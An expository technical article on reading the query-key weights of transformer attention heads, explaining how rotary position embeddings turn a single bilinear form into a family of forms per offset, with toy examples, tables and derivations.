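# Reading query-key weights in transformers with rotary position embeddings

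## What can be read from a head's query and key weights without running the model?

A transformer is the kind of neural network used in almost all current large language models. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers, and the model then outputs a probability for every possible next token. Information moves between tokens only in the attention part of each layer, where several attention heads work in parallel. For each token, a head assigns weights to that token and the ones before it, and brings in information from each in proportion to its weight.

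Researchers usually study heads by running a model on sample texts and recording the attention weights. Weight-only analysis uses only a head's trained parameters, so its results do not depend on the choice of texts. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) worked out the algebra that most of this research still uses in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. It relies on each head having one fixed matrix that scores pairs of tokens. Most current open-weight language models use rotary position embeddings, which make the matrix change with the distance between the two tokens.

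### Inside an attention head

At every layer, each token has a vector of D numbers called its residual stream. D ranges from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. Each layer reads this vector and adds its output to it. A head works in a much smaller space of dimension h, often 64 or 128.

Each score is the dot product of a query from the destination token and a key from the source token, which is either an earlier token or the destination itself. The query is W_Q times the destination's residual vector, and the key is W_K times the source's residual vector, where both matrices have h rows and D columns. (Models also divide the score by √h, a constant that W_Q can absorb and that the formulas below omit.) For each destination, the softmax takes the exponential of every score and divides it by the sum of these exponentials, giving positive weights that sum to 1.

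Two further matrices determine what the head writes. W_V turns the source's residual vector into a value, and W_O maps the value back into the residual stream. Their product, the OV matrix W_OV = W_O W_V, determines what the head adds to the destination per unit of attention on a source. Elhage and colleagues show that one can analyze the query-key part, which determines where each head attends, separately from the OV part, which determines what it moves. In an attention-only model, if one records the attention patterns from one run and holds them fixed in a second, the second run's output is a linear function of the input tokens.

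### The score as a bilinear form

Written out in full, the dot product of query and key is

(W_Q x_dest)ᵀ (W_K x_source) = x_destᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x_source = x_destᵀ W_QK x_source,

with W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K. This D × D matrix defines a bilinear form, which is a function of two vectors that is linear in each of them when the other stays fixed. Doubling the destination vector doubles the score, and if the source vector is a sum of two parts, the score is the sum of the scores of the parts. Because W_QK passes through the small head space, its rank is at most h, however large D is.

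A toy head makes this concrete. Let the residual stream have three dimensions that stand for verb, noun and article, so that "sat" is (1, 0, 0), "cat" is (0, 1, 0) and "the" is (0, 0, 1). Let h = 2, and let the weights be

W_Q = [1 0 0; 0 1 0] and W_K = [0 2 0; 0 0 1],

where a semicolon starts a new row. Then W_QK = [0 2 0; 0 0 1; 0 0 0]. A verb as destination scores 2 with a noun as source, a noun scores 1 with an article, and every other pair scores 0. For the text "the cat sat" the head produces these scores, with the attention weights in brackets:

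| Destination | source "the" | source "cat" | source "sat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | 0 (1.00) | not available | not available |
| "cat" | 1 (0.73) | 0 (0.27) | not available |
| "sat" | 0 (0.11) | 2 (0.79) | 0 (0.11) |

The form is not symmetric. "Sat" as destination scores 2 with "cat" as source, while the reverse pairing would score 0. The score also doesn't depend on the distance between the words. If ten other words stood between "cat" and "sat", it would still be 2.

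### Where the 2021 models put position

Real heads do need to know about order, and the treatment of position decides whether a single matrix is enough. The models that Elhage and colleagues took apart had at most two layers, contained only attention, and typically had 12 heads of dimension 64. In these models a fixed vector p, built from sines and cosines of the token's position, joins the residual vector just before the multiplication by W_Q and W_K. The values never receive it. The score becomes

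(x_dest + p_dest)ᵀ W_QK (x_source + p_source),

which expands into four terms. One is the content score x_destᵀ W_QK x_source from before. Two pair a token's content with the other token's position, and the last, p_destᵀ W_QK p_source, involves positions alone. Only the first depends on the content of both tokens, and its matrix is the same at every distance. In the terms of O'Desky (2026), in *On Attention Heads and Bilinear Forms*, position enters the linear and constant parts of the score and leaves the bilinear part alone, so each head has exactly one bilinear form. The same holds for ALiBi, a scheme that subtracts a penalty proportional to distance from each score.

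A head can still prefer a particular distance under this arrangement. Shifting a sine-and-cosine vector by some number of positions rotates it, so W_QK can make the position-only term largest at, say, one token back. Elhage and colleagues knew that rotary embeddings work differently, and they briefly mention the embeddings' "distorted QK matrices" in an appendix.

GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, adds learned position vectors to the token embeddings before the first layer, so that layer's attention scores can also be separated into terms. In *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) split these scores into six terms involving token, position and bias. From the weights alone, they predicted that two position terms, one rising steadily with the source's position and one wavy, together favour nearby tokens. Attention recorded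 on real text matched the prediction for head 7. In head 1, tokens mostly attended to themselves instead, because the token-to-token scores outweighed the position terms.

### Four ways to read the matrix

The most direct way to read W_QK is to express it in terms of tokens. Let W_E be the embedding matrix, whose columns are the tokens' starting vectors. Then W_Eᵀ W_QK W_E is a table with one row per destination token and one column per source token, and each entry is the score the head gives that pair. With a vocabulary of about 50,000, the table has about 2.5 billion entries, so researchers look at the largest ones. In GPT-2's first layer, Kamoda and colleagues fixed the destination as "iens" and ranked all 50,257 possible sources. For head 7, the top two were " sap" and "Al", the beginnings of "sapiens" and "Aliens". They then measured how well each head's scores pick out token pairs that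 are frequent in real text, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Head 7 reached 0.88, while four of the twelve heads fell below 0.5. One of those four, head 1, scores a token highest with another copy of itself, which appears as a bright diagonal in its table.

Such a table is exact only in the first layer, because later heads read a residual stream that combines the token embeddings with the outputs of earlier layers. Researchers still use the table for later heads. *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (2022) applied it to heads throughout GPT-2 medium, which has 384, and found interpretable pairs in the ones it examined by hand. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) lists refinements, such as passing the embeddings through the model's first feed-forward layer before multiplying. Even in a one-layer model, a small entry is weak evidence.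 As Elhage and colleagues point out, a head may have a weight of zero for a pair because another head already handles that pair.

Singular value decomposition (SVD) can be applied to W_QK without using the vocabulary. It writes W_QK as a sum of at most h pieces, each with a strength σ, a destination direction u and a source direction v, so the score is the sum over pieces of σ (u·x_dest)(v·x_source). The toy head has two pieces: strength 2 from verb to noun, and strength 1 from noun to article. The evidence is mixed on whether the pieces of a real head are as easy to interpret. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) builds its method on this decomposition, but also uses the residual vectors from a particular prompt. *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (2026) notes that Millidge and Black, who found the singular directions of other weight matrices interpretable,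 reported that the method fails on query-key matrices. Both results could hold if the directions are meaningful but hard to name without seeing which text activates them.

Eigenvalues measure something narrower, whether a matrix tends to map things to themselves. An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix only stretches, and the eigenvalue is the stretch factor. Elhage and colleagues first used eigenvalues on the OV side. In W_U W_OV W_E, where W_U is the matrix that turns the final residual vector into next-token scores, a positive eigenvalue means that some combination of tokens raises the scores of those same tokens, which is copying. On the query-key side, positive eigenvalues of the token table indicate matching, meaning that destinations score highly with sources like themselves. A common summary is the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their absolute values,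 which is 1 when all are positive and −1 when all are negative. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in one of the 2021 one-layer models were significantly copying. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) reports a ratio of −0.65 for the query-key matrix of the second head in a two-head model, which it interprets as suppression.

In the toy head, verbs attend to nouns and not to other verbs, so all the eigenvalues are zero and the test misses this clear preference. Elhage and colleagues also warn that a matrix with only positive eigenvalues can still lower the score of some individual tokens, because its eigenvectors need not be at right angles to one another. They treat the test only as strong evidence of copying on average.

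Counting positive and negative eigenvalues can also mislead. Any matrix is the sum of a symmetric part, which treats destination and source alike, and an antisymmetric part. Migliarini noticed that 33 of the 64 largest eigenvalues of one GPT-2 head's symmetric part were negative and suggested that these made the head suppress its own token. But O'Desky inspected 9,512 heads in fourteen models and found that the symmetric part always had exactly h positive and h negative eigenvalues. He proved that building a head from W_Q and W_K forces this balance for nearly all weights, provided h is at most half of D. An even split therefore doesn't indicate what a head does, though the sizes of the eigenvalues may.

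### Composition, previous-token heads and induction heads

The fourth reading concerns pairs of heads. A head in a later layer reads what earlier heads have written, and the earlier head's output can enter its query, its key or its value. For the key, Elhage and colleagues measure this with the composition score

‖W_QK² W_OV¹‖ / (‖W_QK²‖ ‖W_OV¹‖),

where the superscripts number the later and the earlier head and ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The version for queries uses the transpose of W_QK², and the version for values replaces it with W_OV². The researchers then subtract the score that random matrices of the same shapes would give.

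In their two-layer model, this score led to a now well-known pair of heads. A previous-token head attends one token back. An induction head attends to the token after an earlier copy of the current token, which lets the model continue a sequence it has seen before. Suppose a text contains "Mrs Potter" and later reaches "Mrs" again. At "Potter", the previous-token head in the first layer has added the information that the preceding token was "Mrs". The induction head in the second layer builds its key from that information, and the query from the second "Mrs" matches it. The induction head therefore attends to "Potter" and raises its probability as the next token.

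The weights support this account. If it is right, the matrix W_Eᵀ W_QK² W_OV¹ W_E should match tokens with the same or similar tokens, and for the induction heads its eigenvalues were overwhelmingly positive, as were those of their OV circuits. A large composition score does not by itself imply positive eigenvalues, so this result tested the theory. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) later used the sum of those query-key eigenvalues as a test for induction heads. Running the model gave further support, because the heads also continued repeated strings of random tokens, where ordinary language statistics don't help.

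The composition scores were initially wrong because a bug in the team's code multiplied the matrices in the wrong cyclic order, which can change the product's norm but not its eigenvalues. The corrected figure still shows the link to the previous-token head. It also adds other links, including those from a head that attends to the last several tokens and feeds two of the induction heads.

Researchers normally identify a previous-token head by running the model and averaging the head's attention at an offset of 1, where the offset is the destination's position minus the source's. Very few heads attend only to the previous token. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) found that in a small four-layer language model, the clearest previous-token head put only about 60% of its attention on the previous token, while several other heads in the same layer also gave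 it a substantial share.

### Limits that apply to every model

Layer normalisation comes between the residual stream and the head. GPT-2's version subtracts the vector's mean, divides by its standard deviation σ, multiplies by learned factors and adds learned constants. Kamoda and colleagues show that everything except the division folds into the neighbouring weights, leaving a score of x_destᵀ W_QK x_source / (σ_dest σ_source). The destination's σ rescales a whole row of scores, which sharpens or flattens the attention without changing its order. The source's σ differs between tokens and can change which one scores highest. In GPT-2's first layer, the vector at the first position has an exceptionally large σ. Its raw score is negative, so the division moves it closer to zero and gives the first token an unusually high score. One can compute σ from the embeddings in the first layer, but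 in deeper layers it depends on the text.

The softmax also discards information, because adding the same number to every score in a destination's row leaves the attention weights unchanged. *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context* (2023) makes the same point about adding a constant to the whole matrix of scores. In the toy example, adding 5 to each score in the row for "sat" would still give weights of 0.11, 0.79 and 0.11, but it would raise the sum of the table's eigenvalues from 0 to 5 and change its singular values. Two tables that produce the same attention weights can therefore have different eigenvalues and singular values. For the same reason, scores under different destination tokens are not directly comparable, and Elhage and colleagues see no clearly right way to normalise them. Scores from different heads are also hard to compare, since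 each head has its own softmax. Bushnaq and colleagues first rescale each head's scores by that head's mean and standard deviation.

Some models also add constant vectors, called biases, to queries and keys. The key bias contributes an amount that depends on the destination but is the same for every source, so in GPT-2 the softmax cancels it. The query bias adds a term that depends only on the source, which raises the scores of certain tokens at every destination. For head 7 of GPT-2's first layer, Kamoda and colleagues found a correlation of −0.68 between this term and how common the token is, so rarer tokens tend to get more attention. Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma 2 have no such biases. In a rotary model that does have a key bias, the softmax doesn't cancel it, because it contributes a different amount at each offset between source and destination.

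## How do rotary embeddings turn one matrix into many?

With rotary position embeddings, each head computes its queries and keys from content alone, then rotates each one through angles proportional to the token's position. The model adds no position vector to the residual stream. *RoFormer* (Su, Lu and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method, and *CoPE* (2026) calls it the dominant choice in modern large language models.

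### Turning queries and keys

Su and colleagues required the dot product of a query and a key to depend only on the content of the two tokens and the distance between them. They first solved this for a head space of two dimensions, where a length and an angle describe every vector. For the lengths, they took the simplest solution, in which position has no effect. For the angles, they first placed both tokens at the same position m. To meet the requirement, position must add the same amount, φ(m), to the angle of every query and key there. Placing the tokens one position apart shows that φ(m + 1) − φ(m) is the same for all m, so queries and keys turn by a fixed angle ω for each position in the text.

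In two dimensions, the matrix that turns a vector by an angle φ is

[cos φ, −sin φ; sin φ, cos φ].

A real head has h dimensions, which the method groups into h/2 pairs called rotary planes. Numbering the planes b = 0, 1, …, h/2 − 1, plane b turns at the frequency

ω_b = base^(−2b/h)

radians per token, where the base is typically 10,000. Plane 0 turns by one radian, about 57 degrees, per token, and each later plane turns more slowly than the one before it by a constant factor. R(m) stands for the h × h matrix that turns every plane b by mω_b. It consists of 2 × 2 blocks along the diagonal, so the planes never mix, and it preserves the length of any vector.

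Implementations differ in which dimensions they pair. Su and colleagues pair neighbouring dimensions, the first with the second and the third with the fourth. *Dynamic Positional Attention Modulation for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a version that splits the head vector into halves and pairs each entry of one half with the matching entry of the other. Neither is better for the model, because training fits W_Q and W_K to whichever pairing the code uses. Anyone reading the weights has to use the same pairing as the code. The wrong pairing gives the right matrix at offset 0 and wrong matrices at other offsets, so a check at offset 0 will not reveal the mistake.

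### One form for each offset

Let the destination token be at position m and the source token at position n, so that the offset is δ = m − n. The head takes the dot product of the two rotated vectors:

(R(m) W_Q x_dest)ᵀ (R(n) W_K x_source) = x_destᵀ W_Qᵀ R(m)ᵀ R(n) W_K x_source.

Transposing a rotation reverses it, so R(m)ᵀ = R(−m). Successive rotations in the same plane add their angles, so R(−m) R(n) = R(n − m) = R(−δ). The two positions now appear only through their difference, and the score is x_destᵀ B(δ) x_source with

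B(δ) = W_Qᵀ R(−δ) W_K.

*CRoPE* (2026) gives the same expression. The absolute positions cancel only in the dot product. A rotated query on its own still depends on the token's absolute position, as the survey *Position Encoding in Transformers* (2026) notes.

Each B(δ) is a D × D matrix that defines a bilinear form, just as W_QK does in a model without rotary embeddings. A head that can look back over 8,192 positions, counting the destination's own, therefore has 8,192 forms. They are closely related because they share the same W_Q and W_K. Every form responds to the same directions, at most h in the destination vector and at most h in the source vector, and the offset changes only how the head matches one set with the other. O'Desky calculates that, for a single head as wide as the residual stream, learning a separate, unrestricted matrix for each distance would take L·D² parameters for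 a text of L tokens, while rotary attention needs 2D² at any length. With 8,192 tokens, the unrestricted version would have 4,096 times as many parameters.

Papers differ in the sign of the rotation. *RoVE* (García-Castellanos, Weiler and Bekkers, 2026) defines the offset as source minus destination and writes the rotation with a positive sign, which gives the same scores. *Deconstructing Positional Information* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the same offset but transposes the rotation, so its formula rotates the opposite way and doesn't match the dot product of the rotated query and key. The safest check is to rotate one query and one key separately, take their dot product and compare it with the formula. The query and key should point in different directions within a plane, because if they point the same way, the score involves only cosines, which don't depend on the sign of the angle.

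### A head with two planes

The smallest head that shows more than one speed has h = 4. With a base of 10,000, its two planes have frequencies 10,000^0 = 1 and 10,000^(−2/4) = 0.01. Take a pair of tokens whose query and key are both (1, 0) in each plane. Turning two identical unit vectors apart by an angle leaves a dot product equal to the cosine of that angle, so the score is

cos(δ) + cos(0.01 δ).

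| Offset δ | fast plane, cos(δ) | slow plane, cos(0.01 δ) | score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 1.00 | 1.54 |
| 3 | −0.99 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| 6 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.96 |
| 314 | 0.99 | −1.00 | −0.01 |

The two tokens have the same content in every row. The fast plane makes a full turn about every 6.3 tokens, so at offset 3 it points almost backwards and its contribution cancels the slow plane's, and at offset 6 it has nearly returned to its starting angle. The slow plane takes about 628 tokens to make a full turn, so it hardly moves over the first few rows.

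Su and colleagues derive an upper bound on the size of the score to support their claim that the dot product decays as the distance between tokens grows. The bound has one factor that depends on the query and key and another that depends on distance, which they plot falling over the first 250 tokens. Scores can still rise and fall beneath a falling bound, as they do in this example between offsets 3 and 6. A head's weights therefore determine how its scores vary with distance, and one can't assume that a rotary head gives nearby tokens higher scores.

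### What the plain product still describes

At offset 0 the rotation does nothing, so B(0) = W_Qᵀ W_K = W_QK. A rotary head uses this matrix when a token attends to itself. With a frequency of 1 in the first plane, the rotation never returns exactly to its starting point, because no nonzero whole number of tokens is a multiple of 2π.

This changes the meaning of the token table W_Eᵀ W_QK W_E. For a first-layer head without rotary embeddings, each entry is the content score of a pair that could occur in a text. In a rotary model, the diagonal entries are exact scores only for a token attending to itself, not to an earlier copy of the same token, which sits at a non-zero offset. Every other entry scores two different tokens at distance zero, which never happens in a text because two tokens can't share a position. These off-diagonal entries may still be good approximations if the planes that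 matter for the score rotate slowly, but that depends on the head. O'Desky's measurements on trained rotary models use this zero-offset form.

A second difficulty comes from the softmax, which compares all the sources available to one destination. In a rotary head a different matrix has scored each of them. The three-word toy head from the previous section shows the effect if its two head dimensions become one rotary plane of frequency 1. Its single matrix then becomes

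B(δ) = [0, 2 cos δ, sin δ; 0, −2 sin δ, cos δ; 0, 0, 0],

with rows for a verb, noun or article as the destination and columns for the same three as the source. A verb now scores 2 cos δ with a noun, where it used to score 2 at any distance. With "cat" directly before "sat" the score is 1.08, and with ten other words between them it is 0.01. A verb also scores sin δ with an article, a preference that W_QK does not contain at all.

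Suppose the text is now "the cat quietly sat" and the residual vector of "quietly" is zero. The table gives the scores and attention weights for "sat", first as W_QK would predict them and then as the rotary head computes them.

| Source | Offset | Score from W_QK | Weight from W_QK | Actual score | Actual weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | 3 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.32 |
| "cat" | 2 | 2 | 0.71 | −0.83 | 0.12 |
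| "quietly" | 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.28 |
| "sat" | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.28 |

According to W_QK, "cat" should get most of the attention, but the head gives it the least. Using another single offset for every token doesn't fix this. B(2) gives the right score for "cat" but scores "the" at 0.91 instead of 0.14, because "the" is three tokens back. Finding where the head attends requires scoring each source with the form for its own offset. A high score at one offset isn't enough, since a competing token at another offset may score higher.

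Rotary embeddings turn one matrix into many only for the attention scores. The standard design doesn't rotate the values, so the OV matrix is the same at every distance. García-Castellanos and colleagues call this pathway "position-blind" and propose rotating the values as well, which would turn the value matrix into a family of matrices. They report gains over ordinary rotary attention in language models of 124 and 354 million parameters. They also note that DeepSeek-V4, an open-weight model, uses the same operation to remove positional information that leaks into the values because its keys and values share a compressed representation.

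### Why added position vectors leave the form alone

Added position vectors leave W_QK fixed, and O'Desky makes the contrast with rotary models precise by showing that any score of either kind splits in exactly one way into a bilinear part, a part linear in each vector, and a constant. Setting vectors to zero separates them. If P(u, v) is the score at a given pair of positions, the constant is P(0, 0), the linear parts are P(u, 0) − P(0, 0) and P(0, v) − P(0, 0), and the bilinear part is

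P(u, v) − P(u, 0) − P(0, v) + P(0, 0).

For an additive head, this last formula gives W_QK, up to a transpose because O'Desky puts the key first. For a rotary head without biases, the score is zero whenever either vector is zero, so its linear and constant parts vanish and position can act only through the bilinear part.

An additive head can therefore favour a source because of its position, even if the source's residual vector is zero, whereas a rotary head gives such a source a score of 0 at every offset. To attend to the previous token whatever that token is, a rotary head needs the keys of most tokens to share some direction that the rotation can act on.

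Rotary embeddings turn one matrix into many because they multiply by position. Su and colleagues review several earlier schemes that also used relative distance. One, used in the T5 language model, adds a learned number, chosen by distance, to the content score. Another adds a learned vector, also chosen by distance, to the source before the head computes its key. Both leave W_QK as the only form that compares content with content.

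Gu and colleagues tested whether this matters in practice, using six-layer transformers on two artificial tasks. In the first, the model had to classify the distance between two trigger words, which required combining what the words were with where they stood. Rotary embeddings learned this fastest and reached the highest test accuracy, followed by added position vectors. Models with a T5-style bias or no position encoding failed. In the second task, the model counted trigger words, so position was irrelevant, and rotary embeddings nearly matched the models with no positional preference. The results fit the idea that a distance-dependent form helps when content and distance interact. But the performance of added vectors on the first task shows that a model can also learn such interactions with one form per head, probably by combining content and position over several layers. These were small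 models trained on synthetic data, so the size of the advantage may not carry over to language.

The contrast also depends partly on how we write the vectors. O'Desky proves that an additive head becomes purely bilinear if every residual vector gains an extra coordinate equal to 1, because multiplying a linear term by that coordinate makes it bilinear. The enlarged head has a different bilinear form for each pair of absolute positions, not just for each offset as in a rotary head. But only the added row and column vary. The original D × D block, which compares content with content, is always W_QK, whereas in a rotary head that block changes.

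### Which families of forms behave like rotary embeddings

Rotary embeddings are one way to give a head a different form at each distance, and O'Desky classifies the families that share their basic structure. His argument takes place in the head space, on keys u and queries v. Let L_d be the matrix of the form at distance d, so that the score is uᵀ L_d v. He assumes that L_0 is invertible, which is true of rotary attention in the head space, where L_0 is the identity up to scale. (W_QK is not invertible on the residual stream, because its rank is at most h.) He then defines

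T_d = L_0⁻¹ L_d.

T_d is the change one has to make to the query so that the distance-0 form gives the distance-d score, since uᵀ L_0 (T_d v) = uᵀ L_d v. O'Desky calls a family "RoPE-like" if

T_(d+e) = T_d T_e

for all distances that fit in the text. In words, adjusting the query for d tokens and then for e more has the same effect as adjusting it for d + e at once.

He shows that a family has this property exactly when there is one linear map S with T_d = S^d for every d. If we write S for T_1, the composition rule gives T_2 = T_1 T_1 = S², then T_3 = T_2 T_1 = S³, and so on up to the length of the text. Conversely, powers of one map always compose, because S^(d+e) = S^d S^e. For rotary embeddings, S is R(1), the rotation by one position. Turning the query forward by δ has the same effect on the dot product as turning the key back by δ, which is why his forms agree with B(δ).

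The forms at distances 0 and 1 therefore determine all the others, since S = L_0⁻¹ L_1. This restriction rules out, for example, a head whose scores weaken with distance as 1/(1 + d). T_1 would be half the identity, so T_1 T_1 would be a quarter of it, but T_2 would be a third of it, and the family would fail the test. Scores that shrink by 10% with each additional token of distance pass the test with S equal to 0.9 times the identity, even though this S involves no rotation.

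That second case shows that the composition rule alone doesn't lead to rotations. Su and colleagues also chose to leave lengths unchanged in their derivation. Without that choice, they could have multiplied the query at position m by 0.9^m and divided the key at position n by 0.9^n, and the score would still have depended on position only through m − n.

For any invertible S, the head can compute its scores by transforming each query and key once, multiplying a query at position m by S^m and a key at position n by the inverse transpose of S^n. These two transformations are the same at every position exactly when S is orthogonal, meaning that it preserves lengths and angles. Leaving reflections aside, every orthogonal map is a set of plane rotations in a suitable basis, and W_Q and W_K can absorb the change of basis. The designer then only has to choose how fast each plane turns.

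## What does splitting a head by rotation frequency show?

The rotary planes never mix, so the score is a sum of h/2 small dot products, one per plane. *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues, 2024) uses this form. Working out one plane's term gives a formula for B(δ) that doesn't need a new matrix for each offset, and shows how much of a rotary head W_QK leaves out.

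### The cosine part and the sine part

Take plane b. Let q1 and q2 be the two rows of W_Q that produce the query's coordinates in this plane, and k1 and k2 the matching rows of W_K, all treated as column vectors of length D. Within the plane, R(−δ) is the block

[cos(ω_b δ), sin(ω_b δ); −sin(ω_b δ), cos(ω_b δ)],

so the plane's share of W_Qᵀ R(−δ) W_K is

q1 (cos(ω_b δ) k1ᵀ + sin(ω_b δ) k2ᵀ) + q2 (−sin(ω_b δ) k1ᵀ + cos(ω_b δ) k2ᵀ).

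Collecting the cosines and the sines gives two matrices that don't depend on the offset:

A_b = q1 k1ᵀ + q2 k2ᵀ and C_b = q1 k2ᵀ − q2 k1ᵀ.

Adding up the planes gives the whole family:

B(δ) = Σ_b [cos(ω_b δ) A_b + sin(ω_b δ) C_b].

Each plane b has a cosine matrix A_b and a sine matrix C_b, both of rank at most 2. A head of dimension h has h/2 planes, so h fixed matrices describe it at every offset. A 128-dimensional head that can look back over 8,192 positions therefore needs 128 matrices instead of 8,192. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Full Attention Strikes Back*, use the same sum for a single query and key, with one cosine coefficient and one sine coefficient per plane.

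A_b gives the plane's scores before any rotation, and C_b gives its scores after a quarter turn, when the cosine is 0 and the sine is 1. In the one-plane toy head from the previous section, the cosine part A_b scores a verb with a noun at 2 and a noun with an article at 1. The sine part C_b scores a verb with an article at 1 and a noun with another noun at −2. At offset 5 the cosine is 0.28 and the sine is −0.96, so a noun scores 1.92 with a noun five tokens back. That is the head's highest score at that offset, although the corresponding entry of W_QK is 0.

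At offset 0 every cosine is 1 and every sine is 0, so

W_QK = Σ_b A_b.

W_QK therefore contains none of the sine parts and only the sum of the cosine parts, so it doesn't show which cosine part belongs to which frequency. These losses don't depend on notation, because the planes turn at different frequencies and so only one set of cosine and sine parts produces B(δ) at all offsets.

*Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) also points out that the antisymmetric part of W_QK has no effect at offset 0. There the destination and the source are the same token, so the score is xᵀ W_QK x, in which the antisymmetric part always cancels. This is the part that makes W_QK a directed comparison between two tokens, and offset 0 is the only offset where the head uses W_QK unchanged. The asymmetry of the individual A_b still matters at other offsets, where each A_b is multiplied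 by its own cosine.

Complex numbers make the two parts of a plane into one object. *Positional Encoding via Token-Aware Phase Attention* (2025) treats the two coordinates of a query or key in a plane as the real and imaginary parts of one complex number. Doing the same with the weight rows gives

A_b + iC_b = (q1 − iq2)(k1 + ik2)ᵀ,

which one can check by multiplying out the right-hand side. It is a single column times a single row, so it is a complex matrix of rank one. Multiplying it by e^(−iω_b δ) and taking the real part gives back the plane's share of B(δ). Each plane therefore compares one complex direction in the destination with one complex direction in the source, and the offset only changes the phase of the result. A_b and C_b can't vary independently, even though each is a D × D matrix.

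### The offset at which a pair of tokens matches best

Now fix the two residual vectors. In plane b, the query has some length |q| and the key some length |k|. Let φ_b be the angle from the query to the key, counted counterclockwise, before any rotation for position. The cosine part then gives x_destᵀ A_b x_source = |q||k| cos φ_b, the ordinary dot product. The sine part gives x_destᵀ C_b x_source = |q||k| sin φ_b. By the formula for the cosine of a difference, plane b contributes

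|q||k| cos(ω_b δ − φ_b).

The minus sign follows from how the query and key rotate. The destination comes δ tokens after the source, so RoPE rotates its query ω_b δ further than the source's key. If the key starts φ_b ahead of the query, the two point the same way when ω_b δ = φ_b. According to *Phase Structure in Rotary Attention* (2026), the contribution is small when they are about a quarter turn apart and negative when they are about half a turn apart.

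The plane therefore has a preferred offset,

δ = φ_b / ω_b,

with φ_b taken between 0 and 2π. The peak returns after every full turn, that is every 2π/ω_b tokens. Since offsets are whole numbers, the plane usually reaches its peak only approximately. A key that starts slightly behind the query has a φ_b just under 2π, which puts its first peak almost a full turn away. In a slow plane, where the text may cover less than half a turn, such a pair mostly scores lower the further apart the tokens are.

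The sign is easy to get wrong here too. In *Rotary Outliers and Rotary Offset Features in Large Language Models*, Jonasson (2025) writes a plane's contribution as a cosine of the sum of the turn and φ, the counterclockwise angle between query and key, but his later argument works only with a minus sign. He reads an angle of 1 radian in the fastest plane as a preference for the previous token, but with a plus sign, the score at that angle would fall from offset 0 to offset 1.

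Su and colleagues claimed that scores decay with distance, and the formula also shows when this happens. Barbero and colleagues observe that the usual illustration of decay starts from a query and a key that already point the same way, with φ_b = 0 in every plane, so rotation can only lower the score at first. If the two start out of line, rotation can bring them together, and the score then rises with distance. Barbero and colleagues also prove that the expected score is 0 at every offset when queries and keys are drawn independently from a standard Gaussian distribution. In their plots, scores decayed for vectors of all ones but not for Gaussian vectors.

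### A head that attends one token back

If several planes contribute to a score, the pair's preferred offset is the one that maximizes the sum of their cosine terms. In the simplest case, all the terms peak at the same offset. Barbero and colleagues prove that for any non-zero query and any distance r, some key makes the score peak at r. They construct this key by rotating the query forward by r steps in every plane, which sets φ_b = r ω_b. The score becomes the sum over planes of |q|² cos(ω_b (δ − r)), and every term reaches its maximum at δ = r.

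For a previous-token head, r is 1, so the condition is

φ_b = ω_b in every plane that matters,

where a plane matters if its product |q||k| is large enough to affect the ranking of sources. The key must start exactly one token's turn ahead of the query. For a head that attends to its own position, the condition is φ_b = 0.

In the two-plane head from the previous section, with frequencies 1 and 0.01, the query and the key were both (1, 0) in each plane, and the score peaked at offset 0 with a value of 2.00. If we keep the query but turn the key forward by 1 radian in the fast plane and 0.01 radians in the slow one, the score becomes cos(δ − 1) + cos(0.01(δ − 1)).

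| Offset δ | fast plane | slow plane | score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.54 | 1.00 | 1.54 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 1.00 | 1.54 |
| 4 | −0.99 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| 7 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.96 |

The whole curve has moved by one token, so its peak of 2.00 is now at offset 1. The W_QK entry is the value at offset 0, which is 1.54. Someone reading W_QK would conclude that this pair matches less well than the original pair, although its best score is the same.

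W_QK also doesn't show in which direction the match lies. If we instead turn the key backward by the same amounts, so that φ_b = −ω_b, the W_QK score is still 1.54, because the cosine of an angle equals the cosine of its negative. But at offset 1, this pair's score is cos(2) + cos(0.02) = 0.58. The sine parts distinguish the two pairs, since the fast plane's sine coefficient is 0.84 when the key starts ahead and −0.84 when it starts behind.

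A previous-token head must score highest at offset 1 for almost any pair of tokens. In the construction by Barbero and colleagues, all tokens have the same key, and the query is that key turned back by one step in every plane. In a trained model, a direction that most tokens share is enough, provided that W_Q and W_K turn it into a query and a key separated by the required angle in each plane. In a text of fixed length, the score at offset 1 is strictly higher than at any other offset, so making the weights larger widens the gap and can bring the attention on the previous token as close to 1 as desired. Barbero and colleagues also prove that a head without any position encoding can't do this, because two copies of the same token have identical keys and must get identical attention.

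A plane's frequency determines how well it separates neighbouring tokens. One token away from the peak, a plane of frequency 1 loses about 1 − cos(1) = 0.46 of its strength, while a plane of frequency 0.01 loses 0.00005. The slow plane would need to be more than 9,000 times as strong to separate neighbouring tokens as well. But a head that peaks at offset 1 and uses only the fastest plane would attend almost equally to the token 45 back, because 44 radians is almost exactly seven full turns and the cosine returns to 0.9998. In a head of 64 dimensions with base 10,000, the next plane has a frequency of 0.75. At offset 45 it contributes about −0.01 of its strength, which removes most of the false match.

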